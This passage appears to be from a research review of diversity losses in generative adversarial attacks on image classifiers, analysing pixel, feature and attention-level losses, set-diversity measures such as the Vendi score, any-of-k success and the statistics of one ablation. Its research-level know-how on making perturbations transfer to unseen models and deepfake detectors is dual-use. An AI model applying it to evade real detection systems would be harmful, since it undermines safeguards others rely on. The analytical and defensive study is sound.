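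The same formula covers the other levels. With fixed Grad-CAM weights and no normalisation, attention distance is about ‖WJ(δ₁ − δ₂)‖, where W is a diagonal matrix of channel weights. At the final layer, J has only 1,000 rows, so to first order the loss does not reward the many pixel changes that leave every output unchanged. The first pooling layer of VGG-19 has 802,816 activations, more than the image has pixel values, so perhaps few pixel changes leave them all unchanged. A feature loss at such an early layer could behave much like a pixel loss, so the term "feature-level" is not very informative unless the layer is also given.

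The scale of the loss also depends on the choice of layer. Khrulkov and Oseledets computed how strongly a layer can respond, to first order, when no pixel value changes by more than 1, using a norm that depends mostly on the most affected activations. Their tabulated values ranged from about 16 to 139 for ResNet-50 and from about 785 to 3,064 for VGG-19. A diversity weight λ tuned at one layer can therefore be badly wrong at another, unless the distance ignores scale, as cosine distance does.

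A strong response doesn't guarantee a successful attack, either. The perturbation from the VGG-19 layer with the value of 3,064 had a fooling rate of 52%, while the one from the layer with the value of 785 had a rate of 60%. The choice of norm also affects the fooling rate. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, note that the earlier work found higher fooling rates on VGG-19 with norms that emphasise the largest changes. For most of the models they tested, they found nearly the opposite, with the best results from a norm that adds up all the changes. Neither study trained a diversity loss, but training one also requires choosing a layer and a norm.

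### Where the approximation fails

The derivation explains what a feature loss tends to reward, but it is exact only for infinitely small perturbations. For larger ones, it is exact if J is replaced with the average Jacobian along the straight line between the two perturbed images, which can be very different from the Jacobian at the clean image.

One reason is that networks have kinks. A common kind of unit outputs max(0, u), where u is its input, so its output is zero whenever u is negative. If u = −1 on the clean image, the slope there is zero, and under the approximation the unit never contributes to feature distance. But a perturbation that raises u by 3 gives an output of 2, and one that lowers u by 3 gives 0, so the actual distance between the two outputs is 2.

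Another problem is that the softmax makes the linear formula inaccurate. If a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 99.9%, the slope of that probability with respect to the score is only about 0.001. When a perturbation lowers the score by 10 relative to the other class, the formula predicts that the probability will drop to 98.9%, but it actually drops to about 4.3%. The approximation is therefore worst when an attack changes the label of a confidently classified image, which is the case an attacker cares about most.

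How accurate the approximation is at a budget of 10 or 16 depends on the network and the layer. Kuvshinova and colleagues kept their dense comparison attacks at a budget of 10 because earlier work relied on the perturbations being small. Their own attack is derived from the same linear formula, but it can change pixels by the full range. It changes only 5% of the pixels, yet it altered 94.57% of ResNet-101's labels. So the formula can give effective directions even for perturbations well outside the range in which its distances are accurate. The diversity losses don't depend on the formula, since they compute the actual activations.

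### Variety that only the surrogate registers

Each network has its own J. Suppose the surrogate has J = diag(10, 0.1), as before, and the target has J = diag(0.1, 10). Two perturbations that differ by (0.2, 0) have a feature distance of 2 on the surrogate but only 0.02 on the target. Two that differ by (0, 1) have a distance of 0.1 on the surrogate and 10 on the target. A feature loss on the surrogate would favour the first pair, whose features are nearly the same on the target.

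The example is deliberately extreme, and real networks have more in common. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that their perturbations transferred reasonably well between VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. A network's own perturbation sometimes fooled it less often than one made from another network. They attribute this transfer to different architectures all learning to detect edges and similar low-level patterns. They got their best perturbations from layers near the input, and Kuvshinova and colleagues later found the same. This suggests that a diversity loss at an early layer might reward differences that more networks respond to, but feature distance may also be most like pixel distance there.

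Kim and colleagues compared their attack with FIA, an earlier attack that disrupts features according to their importance for the classifier's decision, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. FIA moved the surrogate's features further from those of the original image (0.978 on average, against 0.859 for their attack), but it moved an unseen ResNet's features less (0.693 against 0.963). A larger feature change in the surrogate can therefore come with a smaller one in another network, and there is no obvious reason why this would not also happen with distances between two perturbations. The comparison is only weak evidence about diversity losses, though, because the two attacks differ in many other ways.

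Attention weighting was meant to focus on features that many networks share. But the weights also come from the surrogate, so they show which features are important for that network's predictions.

Another remedy is to measure diversity in several networks. When Mopuri and colleagues trained NAG against an ensemble, they summed the fooling and diversity terms over all the networks. Cosine distance between softmax outputs limits each network's contribution to the diversity score to 1 per image. With four surrogates, two perturbations that produce different outputs in only one network can get at most a quarter of the maximum score. With an unbounded Euclidean distance, the most sensitive network could dominate the sum.

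### When one perturbation of a pair fails

Another problem with comparing outputs is that the diversity term rewards a pair of perturbations when one fools the network and the other leaves the correct prediction unchanged, because their outputs are very different.

Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and horse correctly classifies a batch of cat images. For simplicity, assume that a perturbation has the same effect on every image in the batch and that both loss terms are averages. The table shows the class probabilities under each of two perturbations and the total loss with λ = 1, which the generator tries to minimize.

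| Pair | Output under δ₁ | Output under δ₂ | Cosine distance | Fooling loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fool, different classes | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 0.89 | 0.05 | −0.84 |
| One fools, one narrowly fails | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.63 | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Both fool, same class | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One fools, one clearly fails | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.89 | 1.18 | 0.29 |
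| Both clearly fail | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Cosine distance alone gives the same diversity score to a pair in which one perturbation clearly fails and a pair that fools the network into two different classes. The fooling term, −log(1 − q′_c), separates them because it is 2.30 for the failed perturbation and only 0.05 for a successful one. It also pushes harder on the perturbation that needs to change. Its slope with respect to the score of the original class is q′_c, so the push on a perturbation that leaves the network 90% confident in that class is 18 times as strong as the push on one that leaves it 5% confident.

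The fooling term has no upper limit, while the cosine distance can't exceed 1, so with λ = 1 no amount of diversity makes up for a sufficiently confident failure. But in the table, the pair with a narrow failure still scores better than the pair that fools the network twice in the same way. If the remaining probability is split evenly between dog and horse, this stays true until the failed perturbation leaves the network about 82% confident in "cat". Raising λ lets diversity outweigh more confident failures, and above about 1.27, even the pair with the clear failure would score better than two identical successes.

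The total loss is lowest for pairs of perturbations that lead to different wrong classes, so a generator that can find such pairs gains nothing from a perturbation that fails to fool the classifier. It may not always find them. The same survey of universal perturbations describes research in which most perturbed images received one dominant label, and a generator that can easily reach only one wrong class will either keep producing that class or sometimes fail. As a further safeguard, Mopuri and colleagues stopped training when performance peaked on 1,000 held-out images. If they measured performance by fooling rate, this would have ruled out a generator that had lost too much of its ability to fool the classifier.

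Rewarding mixed results is sometimes useful. Two perturbations that fool the network on opposite halves of the images have high any-of-2 success, which is what an attacker with several tries wants. But the loss gives the same value to a pair in which δ₁ always works and δ₂ never does, because it only sums distances image by image.

Losses on intermediate layers have a milder form of the same problem. A perturbation that barely changes the features is far from one that changes them a lot, so the pair counts as diverse even if one of them is useless. In the objective of Kim and colleagues, L_cls and L_attn both discourage this, but L_div has by far the largest weight. They found that raising that weight above 1,000 lowered the success rate, which they attribute to the generator no longer disrupting features strongly enough.

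## Measuring a finished set: how much its members differ and how well they transfer

An improvement in a diversity loss during training shows only that the generator has become better at satisfying that loss. A measure that the loss did not optimise helps show whether the finished perturbations differ. Researchers have compared pixels, predicted labels and features, and have also tested whether a varied set is better for training a defence. Transfer has to be measured separately on unseen models, and the result depends on whether one scores the perturbations individually or together.

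### Cosines between perturbations

The usual pixel measure is the cosine of the angle between two perturbations:

cos(δ₁, δ₂) = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ ‖δ₂‖)

Unlike pixel distance, cosine similarity doesn't change when a perturbation gets stronger. Cosines close to 1 throughout a set are a clear sign of mode collapse, but low cosines are harder to interpret.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took cosines of at most 0.1 between perturbations as evidence of diversity. Park, Wei and colleagues disagreed in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021). They computed universal perturbations that push images towards one chosen class, using a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad classes such as "bird" and "feline". Repeated runs for the same class gave perturbations that looked alike. In a footnote, they doubt that an inner product of pixels is the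 right measure, and think the earlier perturbations probably also had very similar content.

Their experiments with shifted perturbations support this doubt. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when Park and colleagues moved them across the image, while image-specific ones fell to the chance level of 10% after a shift of more than eight pixels. The explanation they sketch is short. Let T be a shift that wraps around the edges of the image. A universal perturbation δ works on most images, so it should also work on the shifted image T(x). Moving the result back gives

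T⁻¹(T(x) + δ) = x + T⁻¹(δ)

If the classifier mostly ignores shifts, it gives x + T⁻¹(δ) the same label as T(x) + δ, so the shifted perturbation T⁻¹(δ) also fools it on x. Every universal perturbation therefore has many shifted copies that attack in roughly the same way, even if their cosines are low. Taking the highest cosine over all possible shifts would be a stricter test.

Judging perturbations by eye is subjective but probably informative here. Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from a perturbation and tested each one alone. The patches that worked best were also those in which a person could most easily recognise the target class. Much of what the classifier responds to therefore seems to be visible to people.

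They then tried to make the perturbations more varied by adding a penalty that pushed the network's internal representations towards orthogonality at several layers. The results still looked similar, with the same motifs in different places. One likely reason is that convolutional layers preserve position. Moving a motif far enough moves its activations too, so two sets of activations can be orthogonal even if they contain the same features. A feature-level loss can therefore also reward superficial variety. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would prevent moved motifs from counting as variety.

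Targeting narrower classes worked better. Park and colleagues trained another classifier on 60 finer labels and computed a perturbation for each of six kinds of bird. The perturbations were visibly different: one showed the outline of a chicken and another the neck of an ostrich. The method needs the finer labels, and Park and colleagues leave open whether a model trained only on the broad classes could produce the same variety.

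They did not report a transfer test for either method. Their transfer experiments compared universal with image-specific perturbations, and the image-specific ones transferred better. A training experiment came closest to testing the value of variety. They added perturbations to images, labelled each image with the class its perturbation aimed at, and trained a new classifier on these images. If that classifier does well on ordinary images, the perturbations must contain features that help to recognise the classes. Accuracy was 23.2% with universal perturbations and 74.5% with image-specific ones. Using a larger number of distinct universal perturbations raised accuracy only marginally, and making them more visually diverse also had a limited effect.

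This is some evidence against the idea that varied perturbations exploit more of the features that models share. But Park and colleagues give no figures for the more varied sets, and training a classifier on perturbations is a different task from using them to fool one.

### Counting predicted labels

A set of perturbations can also be diverse in the mistakes it causes. To measure this for NAG, Mopuri and colleagues added ten generated perturbations to 50,000 validation images and averaged the ten histograms of labels predicted by VGG-F. They then counted how many of the most frequent labels were needed to cover 95% of the predictions. The count was 257 for NAG, 48.6% higher than the 173 for the earlier algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

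The count helps identify dominant labels, the few wrong answers that a perturbation produces most often. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found these by drawing an arrow from each true class to the wrong label that most of its images received. On GoogLeNet, the arrows formed separate groups, and most arrows in a group led to one label. The researchers suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

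However, the count is a seriously flawed measure of set diversity, because averaging the histograms of ten identical perturbations gives the same histogram as using one of them. A completely collapsed generator therefore scores well if its single perturbation sends different images to many different classes.

Failed attacks raise the count too. The validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, so for a perfect classifier on unperturbed images, it would take 950 labels to cover 95% of the predictions. A perturbation with no effect would therefore score much higher than NAG. Failed attacks probably don't explain the gap between 257 and 173, because the two methods had almost equal fooling rates on VGG-F (94.1% and 93.7%).

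Mopuri and colleagues credit the higher count to their diversity loss, but NAG also differs from the earlier algorithm in its fooling loss and its use of a generator. To separate these effects, they would have needed to train the same generator without the diversity term. The measure is also close to what they optimised, since their loss rewarded different softmax outputs.

It would be better to compare labels on the same image:

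disagreement = share of triples (x, i, j), with i ≠ j, for which f(x + δᵢ) ≠ f(x + δⱼ)

This measure is zero for identical perturbations. But it also counts a disagreement when one perturbation fools the classifier and the other doesn't, so it should be restricted to cases where both fool it.

### Spread in feature space

Two perturbations can produce the same label through different features. To show this variety in features, Kim and colleagues plotted the features of images perturbed by their own attack and by FIA, the earlier attack on important features. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to project the features onto two of the directions along which they vary most. The FIA points formed a dense cluster, while those from their attack were widely spread. The plots cover both the surrogate, Inception-v3, and an unseen ResNet, so the spread is less likely to reflect only quirks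 of the surrogate.

However, FIA has no latent code to vary its results, so a tight cluster is expected. The plot shows that a generator with random codes produces more varied features than an attack without them, but not how much the diversity loss contributed, because the comparison doesn't include the same generator trained without that loss. A two-dimensional plot can also hide variation in the other dimensions.

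A number would make the spread easier to compare between methods. If Fᵢ is the feature vector for the i-th perturbed image and F̄ is the average of all k vectors, a natural choice is

S = (1/k) Σ ‖Fᵢ − F̄‖²

The spread S is zero when all perturbations produce the same features. It is also different from the average distance to the clean image's features F₀, which Kim and colleagues give beside the plots. The two are related by

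(1/k) Σ ‖Fᵢ − F₀‖² = S + ‖F̄ − F₀‖²

The last term is the shift that all the perturbations have in common. A set can therefore be far from the clean image either because its members differ or because they all push the features the same way. On the unseen ResNet, the average distance was larger for Kim and colleagues' attack than for FIA, but that figure alone doesn't show which of the two was responsible. (They averaged plain distances rather than squared ones, so the equation applies only approximately.)

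S depends on the layer and on the scale of the features, and one extreme member can make an otherwise uniform set look varied.

### Scoring the whole set at once

Average pairwise distances also don't show how a set is organised. Two pairs of duplicate perturbations can have the same average distance as four perturbations that are all moderately different. The Vendi score can distinguish these sets. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced it for machine learning in general.

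To compute it, one chooses a similarity function that equals 1 for identical items and fills a k × k matrix K with the similarities of all pairs. (The function must also be positive semidefinite, which rules out negative eigenvalues. The cosine qualifies.) If λ₁, …, λ_k are the eigenvalues of K/k, then

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can be treated as proportions, and the sum in the score's formula, including its minus sign, is their entropy. The score ranges from 1, when all members are identical and one eigenvalue is 1, to k, when all are completely dissimilar and every eigenvalue is 1/k. Friedman and Dieng interpret the score as the effective number of dissimilar items in the set.

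The determinant of K is another measure of the whole set, though its logarithm is often used instead. The determinant equals the squared volume spanned by the items in the feature space implied by the similarity function. The table compares these measures for sets of four perturbations.

| Set of four perturbations | Average dissimilarity of pairs | Vendi score | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 | 0 |
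| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Two unrelated pairs of duplicates | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| Every pair with similarity 1/3 | 0.67 | 3.46 | 0.59 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Friedman and Dieng point out that the determinant is zero whenever the set contains a duplicate. The score is therefore the same for a generator with one duplicate as for one that has collapsed completely. The determinant could still work well as a training loss, since its logarithm penalizes near-duplicates heavily.

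Average dissimilarity has the opposite weakness in large sets, where it barely rises as the number of types grows. If a generator's output falls into ten equally common and unrelated types, the average is about 0.90. With twenty types it is only about 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items whose diversity they had varied in a controlled way. They distinguish variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly the items divide among them) and disparity (how different the types are). All three matter for a perturbation generator. For example, a generator that can produce five types but returns the same one for 96% of codes has some variety but very poor balance.

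Average pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score, on all three components, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. On real text, the Vendi score's ranking of the collections correlated with the correct order at 0.77 on average. The best overall measure, the entropy of a graph built from the items, reached 0.88. The log-determinant ranked disparity perfectly on simulated data, but its correlation fell to 0.24 on text. These tests used collections of simulated vectors and Wikipedia sentences that were much larger than most sets of perturbations, so the exact ranking of measures may not carry over to perturbations.

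Even a well-designed whole-set score can mislead if its similarity function is poor. If every pair among Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' five universal perturbations had a cosine of exactly 0.1, their Vendi score would be 4.91 out of 5, although the patterns look alike. Independent noise would score even closer to 5. Cosine similarity can also make the score too low. For a perturbation and its negative, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so the pair has a Vendi score of 1, the same as a single item, even though the two are as far apart in pixels as perturbations of that strength can be. Su and colleagues found that the performance of some measures also depended on the network used to turn sentences into vectors. This is a reason to compute similarities between perturbations from the features of several networks, including some other than the surrogate.

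Low diversity isn't always a defect, because the directions that perturbations share can work across many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took many images and found, for each one, the smallest perturbation that changed CaffeNet's label. These perturbations lay mostly in a small subspace. A random vector from a 100-dimensional version of that subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a fully random vector of the same length. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score together with a measure of quality, which for an attack would be its success rate.

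### Training a defence on the set

If a set covers many ways of fooling a classifier, training on it should protect the classifier against more attacks. Kim and colleagues used this as an indirect test of diversity. They trained Inception-v3 on Caltech101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes, with adversarial images from their generator. They compared a version of the generator trained with the diversity loss to one trained without it.

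| Test images | Accuracy without diversity loss | Accuracy with diversity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.18% | 90.88% |
| FGSM | 80.80% | 85.92% |
| I-FGSM | 85.62% | 88.21% |
| PGD | 86.66% | 89.25% |
| Kim and colleagues' attack | 86.95% | 89.62% |

Accuracy under the four attacks was 3.24 percentage points higher on average with the diversity loss. But accuracy on clean images also rose, by 1.70 points, so part of the gain may reflect a better classifier. The average drop in accuracy under attack shrank by only 1.54 points, from 4.17 to 2.63. The test set had 1,349 images, so the gain of 2.59 points under PGD amounts to about 35 images. Kim and colleagues give only one result for each classifier, and retraining from a different random start might change the difference noticeably.

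A more serious problem is that they made all the test images on an undefended classifier. The PGD images reduced that classifier's accuracy to 2.59%, but none of the test images were designed to fool the defended classifiers. A classifier trained on FGSM images was more accurate on the PGD test images (83.99%) than on clean ones (79.24%). The test therefore measures resistance to attacks transferred from an undefended model. An attacker who computes new perturbations against the defended classifier could reduce its accuracy much further.

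When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their fine-tuned VGG-F in this way, the fooling rate was still 76.2%. They fine-tuned the network again on ten new perturbations computed against it, but this brought no further improvement, and the next attack had a fooling rate of 80.0%.

In a larger test of varied training, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026, *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*) trained five detectors to classify images of faces as real or fake. They used one dataset, FaceForensics++, and replaced a fifth of the training images with adversarial ones made with FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which alters both pixels and the image's frequencies. The variety came from using several attacks and several surrogates, not from a diversity loss. The table gives the average attack success rate, so lower is better for the defender. "Same detector" means the test attacks came from an undefended detector of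 the same design.

| Adversarial training images | Same dataset, same detector | Same dataset, other detector | New dataset, same detector | New dataset, other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, one surrogate | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Three attacks, one surrogate | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Three attacks, all surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

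More varied training helped a great deal on the original dataset. Training on images from all the surrogates was especially effective against attacks made on other detectors, the case most relevant to transfer. The benefit disappeared on the new dataset, Celeb-DF-V2. Serrano and colleagues describe the most varied training as giving modest reductions there, but the average success rates they report for it are slightly higher than without adversarial training. Training on FPBA alone gave the lowest success rates on the new dataset. These were 47.5% for attacks made on the same detector, using one surrogate, and 48.9% for attacks made on other detectors, using several.

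The results on the new dataset are hard to interpret because the success rate counts every attacked image that a detector gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. The detectors were already much less reliable on clean images from that dataset.

Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third, which better tests whether training on varied attacks protects against a new one. Averaging their results for individual detectors lets us compare training on two attacks with training on one. All figures are for the original dataset and the same detector.

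| Attack left out of training | Success after training on one other attack | Success after training on both others |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.6% (FGSM) or 52.3% (FPBA) | 29.7% |
| FGSM | 31.1% (PGD) or 32.1% (FPBA) | 29.7% |
| FPBA | 29.5% (PGD) or 43.4% (FGSM) | 35.7% |

Training on a more varied set clearly helped against PGD but made little difference against FGSM. Against FPBA, training on PGD alone worked better than training on both PGD and FGSM. A varied set can therefore improve a defence, but how much depends on whether the variety covers the attack the defence later faces. This makes defence training an unreliable measure of set diversity, because a different choice of test attacks could change which set looks more varied.

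### Mean success and any-of-k success

An attacker cares more about success on the target than about any of these measures, but mean success and any-of-k success can give very different pictures of the same set. Any-of-k success, which needs only one working member per image, can't be lower than the best member's success rate or higher than the sum of all the rates. Where it falls between these limits depends on how much the members' successes overlap. If every member has the same success rate p and the successes are independent, any-of-k success is

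1 − (1 − p)^k

| Three perturbations | Mean success | Any-of-3 success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% each, fooling the same images | 60% | 60% |
| 60% each, independent | 60% | 93.6% |
| 50% each, independent | 50% | 87.5% |
| 26.3% each, independent | 26.3% | 60% |

Suppose a generator produces the set in the first row without a diversity loss and the set in the third row with one. Mean success falls by 10 points, while any-of-3 success rises by 27.5 points. A paper could present either result as its main finding about how diversity affects transfer. The last row is a more extreme case, in which the perturbations have lost more than half of their individual strength but any-of-3 success is still as high as before.

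Complete independence is unlikely because some images are easier to misclassify than others. If each perturbation fools the target on 90% of the easy half of the images and 30% of the hard half, mean success is again 60%. Even if the perturbations succeed independently within each half, any-of-3 success is 99.9% on the easy images and 65.7% on the hard ones, or 82.8% overall. The perturbations mostly fail on the same hard images, which limits how much variety among them can raise any-of-3 success.

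Any-of-k success also rises with k. Ten independent perturbations that each work on 20% of images have an any-of-10 success of 89.3%, so the figures for two sets are comparable only if the sets are the same size. An attacker needs up to k attempts per image to achieve this success rate, which is realistic against a service that accepts repeated uploads but not against one that blocks an account after the first suspicious image.

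Mopuri and colleagues report the mean fooling rate. For ten perturbations from the VGG-F generator tested on VGG-16, it was 52.93%, with a standard deviation of 8.50 points. If the rates roughly follow a normal distribution, the best of ten would typically fool VGG-16 on about 66% of images. Reporting only the best member's rate can also make a varied set look good, because the best rate lies further above the mean when the rates differ more. An attacker can't know which member is best without trying them on the target or a similar model.

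## The direct comparison of pixel, feature and attention levels

Only one published experiment seems to have changed the level at which a diversity loss measures distance, kept the rest of the attack the same, and tested the results on unseen models. Kim and colleagues report this small ablation of their Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA) in the appendix to their 2022 paper.

### Networks, images and scoring

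ADA's generator is based on a U-Net, a network that compresses an image in stages and then expands it back to full size. Kim and colleagues used three stages in each direction and fed the latent code into every compressing stage. They trained the generator on 10,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, with 100 passes in batches of eight, or 125,000 updates. They tested it on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with a perturbation budget of 16.

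The comparison used five classifiers: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, ResNet-v2 and VGG16. Each of the first four served in turn as the surrogate, with the others as unseen targets. All five are convolutional networks from 2014 to 2016, which were common in transfer studies of the time, and none is a vision transformer.

Besides the success rate on each target, Kim and colleagues report an "ensemble" rate, for which they combined the class scores of all four unseen targets into a single prediction. This rate differs from both the mean of the four rates and any-of-k success. It isn't a fifth independent test, because it uses the same four networks.

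Kim and colleagues don't state how many latent codes they drew for each test image. If they drew one, which is the natural reading, their rates estimate mean success.

### ADA against earlier attacks

The main experiment compared ADA with five attacks that compute each perturbation by following gradients. The strongest of the five was FIA, which attacks important features. Each cell below gives ADA's success rate and then FIA's, in per cent.

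| Surrogate | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2 | VGG16 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | – | 88.9 / 84.2 | 82.9 / 80.1 | 82.4 / 69.3 | 95.2 / 85.6 | 85.3 / 77.6 |
| Inception-v4 | 85.2 / 83.3 | – | 67.6 / 78.5 | 79.0 / 74.6 | 89.5 / 85.2 | 79.5 / 78.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 82.5 / 81.6 | 89.4 / 77.1 | – | 80.7 / 66.9 | 89.4 / 81.9 | 85.9 / 74.8 |
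| ResNet-v2 | 79.7 / 81.2 | 90.9 / 76.7 | 71.9 / 74.5 | – | 93.1 / 82.9 | 80.6 / 74.1 |

ADA did better than FIA in 13 of the 16 pairings of a surrogate with a single target, and its average lead over all 16 was 5.3 points. Its lead on the ensemble ranged from 1.2 points with Inception-v4 as the surrogate to 11.1 with Inception-ResNet-v2. The later ablation used only Inception-ResNet-v2, where ADA's lead was largest, so we don't know whether the levels would compare the same way on the other surrogates.

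Kim and colleagues argue that ADA overfits less than earlier attacks, and point out that its lead grows when the target's architecture is less like the surrogate's. The lead does grow with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, from 4.7 and 2.8 points on the two other Inception networks to 13.1 on ResNet-v2 and 9.6 on VGG16. The pattern is weaker with other surrogates. Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 have similar architectures, but ADA leads by 12.3 points when Inception-ResNet-v2 is the surrogate and Inception-v4 is the target, and trails by 10.9 when the two are swapped.

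Kim and colleagues report that ADA also outperformed FIA against an ensemble of two adversarially trained classifiers, 46.2% to 41.6%, although FIA did slightly better against one of the two.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of diversity, because ADA differs from FIA in having a generator, in training on 10,000 images before it is applied to the test set, and in its attention loss. Any of these could account for the lead.

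### The three-level ablation

For the ablation, Kim and colleagues replaced the attention representations in the diversity loss, first with the perturbed images and then with the features of those images. Inception-ResNet-v2 was the surrogate throughout. The table gives success rates in per cent and gains in percentage points. The gains and the mean are calculated from the published rates.

| Tested on | Pixel | Feature | Attention | Feature over pixel | Attention over feature |
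|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 85.2 | 0.2 | 8.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 79.0 | 85.2 | 89.4 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-v2 | 73.8 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| VGG16 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 89.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean of these four | 79.3 | 81.7 | 86.2 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Ensemble | 74.8 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Surrogate itself | 91.7 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In every row, the attention-level loss ranks first, the feature-level loss second and the pixel-level loss last. Kim and colleagues conclude that the feature-level loss beats the pixel-level one because it makes the generator disrupt features in varied ways. They conclude that the attention-level loss is better still because disrupting features in varied ways doesn't necessarily vary the attention.

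Feature-level diversity ranks above pixel-level diversity, but its advantage is very uneven across models. On two of the four unseen networks, the gain is 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000. Most of the gain on single models comes from Inception-v4. The ensemble gain of 7.7 points is larger than the gain on any network in the ensemble.

Feature-level perturbations could do much better on the ensemble and only a little better on each network, because the ensemble depends on how strongly each network favours its answer. Suppose a perturbation narrowly fools three networks into three different wrong classes and the fourth remains confident in the right one. The combined scores may still favour the right class. Feature-level perturbations could prevent this by lowering the score of the right class further, or by leading several networks to the same mistake. Kim and colleagues don't report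 the scores or wrong labels that would show whether this happened.

Even the pixel-level variant did about as well as FIA with the same surrogate. It averaged 79.3% on the four unseen networks, against 76.9% for FIA, and both scored 74.8% on the ensemble. So measuring diversity in features or attention was not the main reason ADA was competitive with FIA here.

### How much could be chance

A success rate measured on 1,000 images would come out slightly differently on another 1,000. The standard error of a rate p measured on n images is

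√( p(1 − p) / n )

which is 1.26 points for p = 0.80 and n = 1,000. For the difference between two such rates measured on separate sets of images, the squared errors add up, giving √(1.26² + 1.26²) ≈ 1.8 points. Differences of up to about 3.5 points would then be unremarkable even if the two attacks were equally good.

By this standard, the gains from features over pixels on Inception-v4 (3.6 standard errors) and the ensemble (4.2) are too large for the choice of test images to explain. The gain on ResNet-v2 is only 1.5 standard errors, and those on Inception-v3 and VGG16 are indistinguishable from zero. The gain from attention over features is clear on Inception-v3, between about 2 and 3 standard errors on Inception-v4, ResNet-v2 and the ensemble, and easily small enough to be noise on VGG16.

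This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because all the variants attacked the same 1,000 images. Some images are easy for every attack and others resist them all, and neither kind tells us which attack is better. Only the images on which two attacks have different outcomes matter. If b is the share that only the feature-level attack gets wrong answers on, and c the share for which only the pixel-level attack does, the gain is b − c and its standard error is

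√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

On ResNet-v2, b − c is 0.029. If the outcomes of the two attacks differed on 10% of the images, the standard error would be 1.0 point and the gain would be fairly clear. If they differed on 37%, which is roughly what independent successes would give, the standard error would be 1.9 points, as in the unpaired calculation. Kim and colleagues give only the totals, so b and c are not known separately. Publishing the outcome for each image would reveal both without new experiments.

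Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. A generator starts from random weights and sees random codes and batches, so training it again with the same loss gives a different generator with a somewhat different success rate. The standard errors above measure only how the results for these three trained generators would vary with other test images. A larger test set wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from training.

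Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the size of this variation is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that the success rate had a standard deviation of 2 points across training runs. The difference between two generators would then have a standard error of 2.8 points from training variation alone, and about 3.4 points with the unpaired sampling error included. The ensemble gain from features over pixels would still be 2.3 standard errors, but the gain on Inception-v4 would fall below 2 standard errors.

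For the same reason, the consistent order across targets is weaker evidence than it seems. Every number in a column comes from one generator, so if that generator happened to train well, it would probably score better on all the targets.

### What the diversity weight does

Kim and colleagues tested diversity-loss weights of 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, using the attention-level loss and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and reported the results in a plot without a table. Adding the loss generally improved transfer, with the best overall result at 1,000 and lower success at 10,000. Success on Inception-v4 instead peaked at 100, a weight that clearly hurt success on the other unseen networks.

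They explain these results through overfitting. With too little diversity, the generator learns to exploit features specific to Inception-v3. Inception-v4 has a similar design and shares many of those features, so the attack still works on it but fails on networks with different designs. With too much diversity, training favors varied perturbations over effective ones.

Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. When they lowered the weight of the attention loss, success again rose on Inception-v4 and fell on the other unseen networks. The attention loss compares a single perturbed image with the clean one, so it doesn't reward variety. Both changes give a larger share of the objective to the classification loss, the term most closely tied to the surrogate's decision. The diversity loss may therefore help largely by rewarding disrupted attention, as the attention loss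 does.

The drop at 10,000 could also come from how the loss terms are weighted against each other. Kim and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying the whole objective by ten therefore changes little, and only the ratios between the weights matter. Raising the diversity weight from 1,000 to 10,000 is then much like cutting the other two terms, which directly reward a successful attack, to a tenth. This agrees with their explanation for high weights, but it would happen with almost any extra term, useful or not.

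One could test whether variety or feature disruption improves transfer by replacing the diversity loss with a stronger attention loss and adjusting its weight until the features move as far from those of the clean image, on average, as they did with the diversity loss. If transfer were just as good, variety would not be the cause of the improvement.

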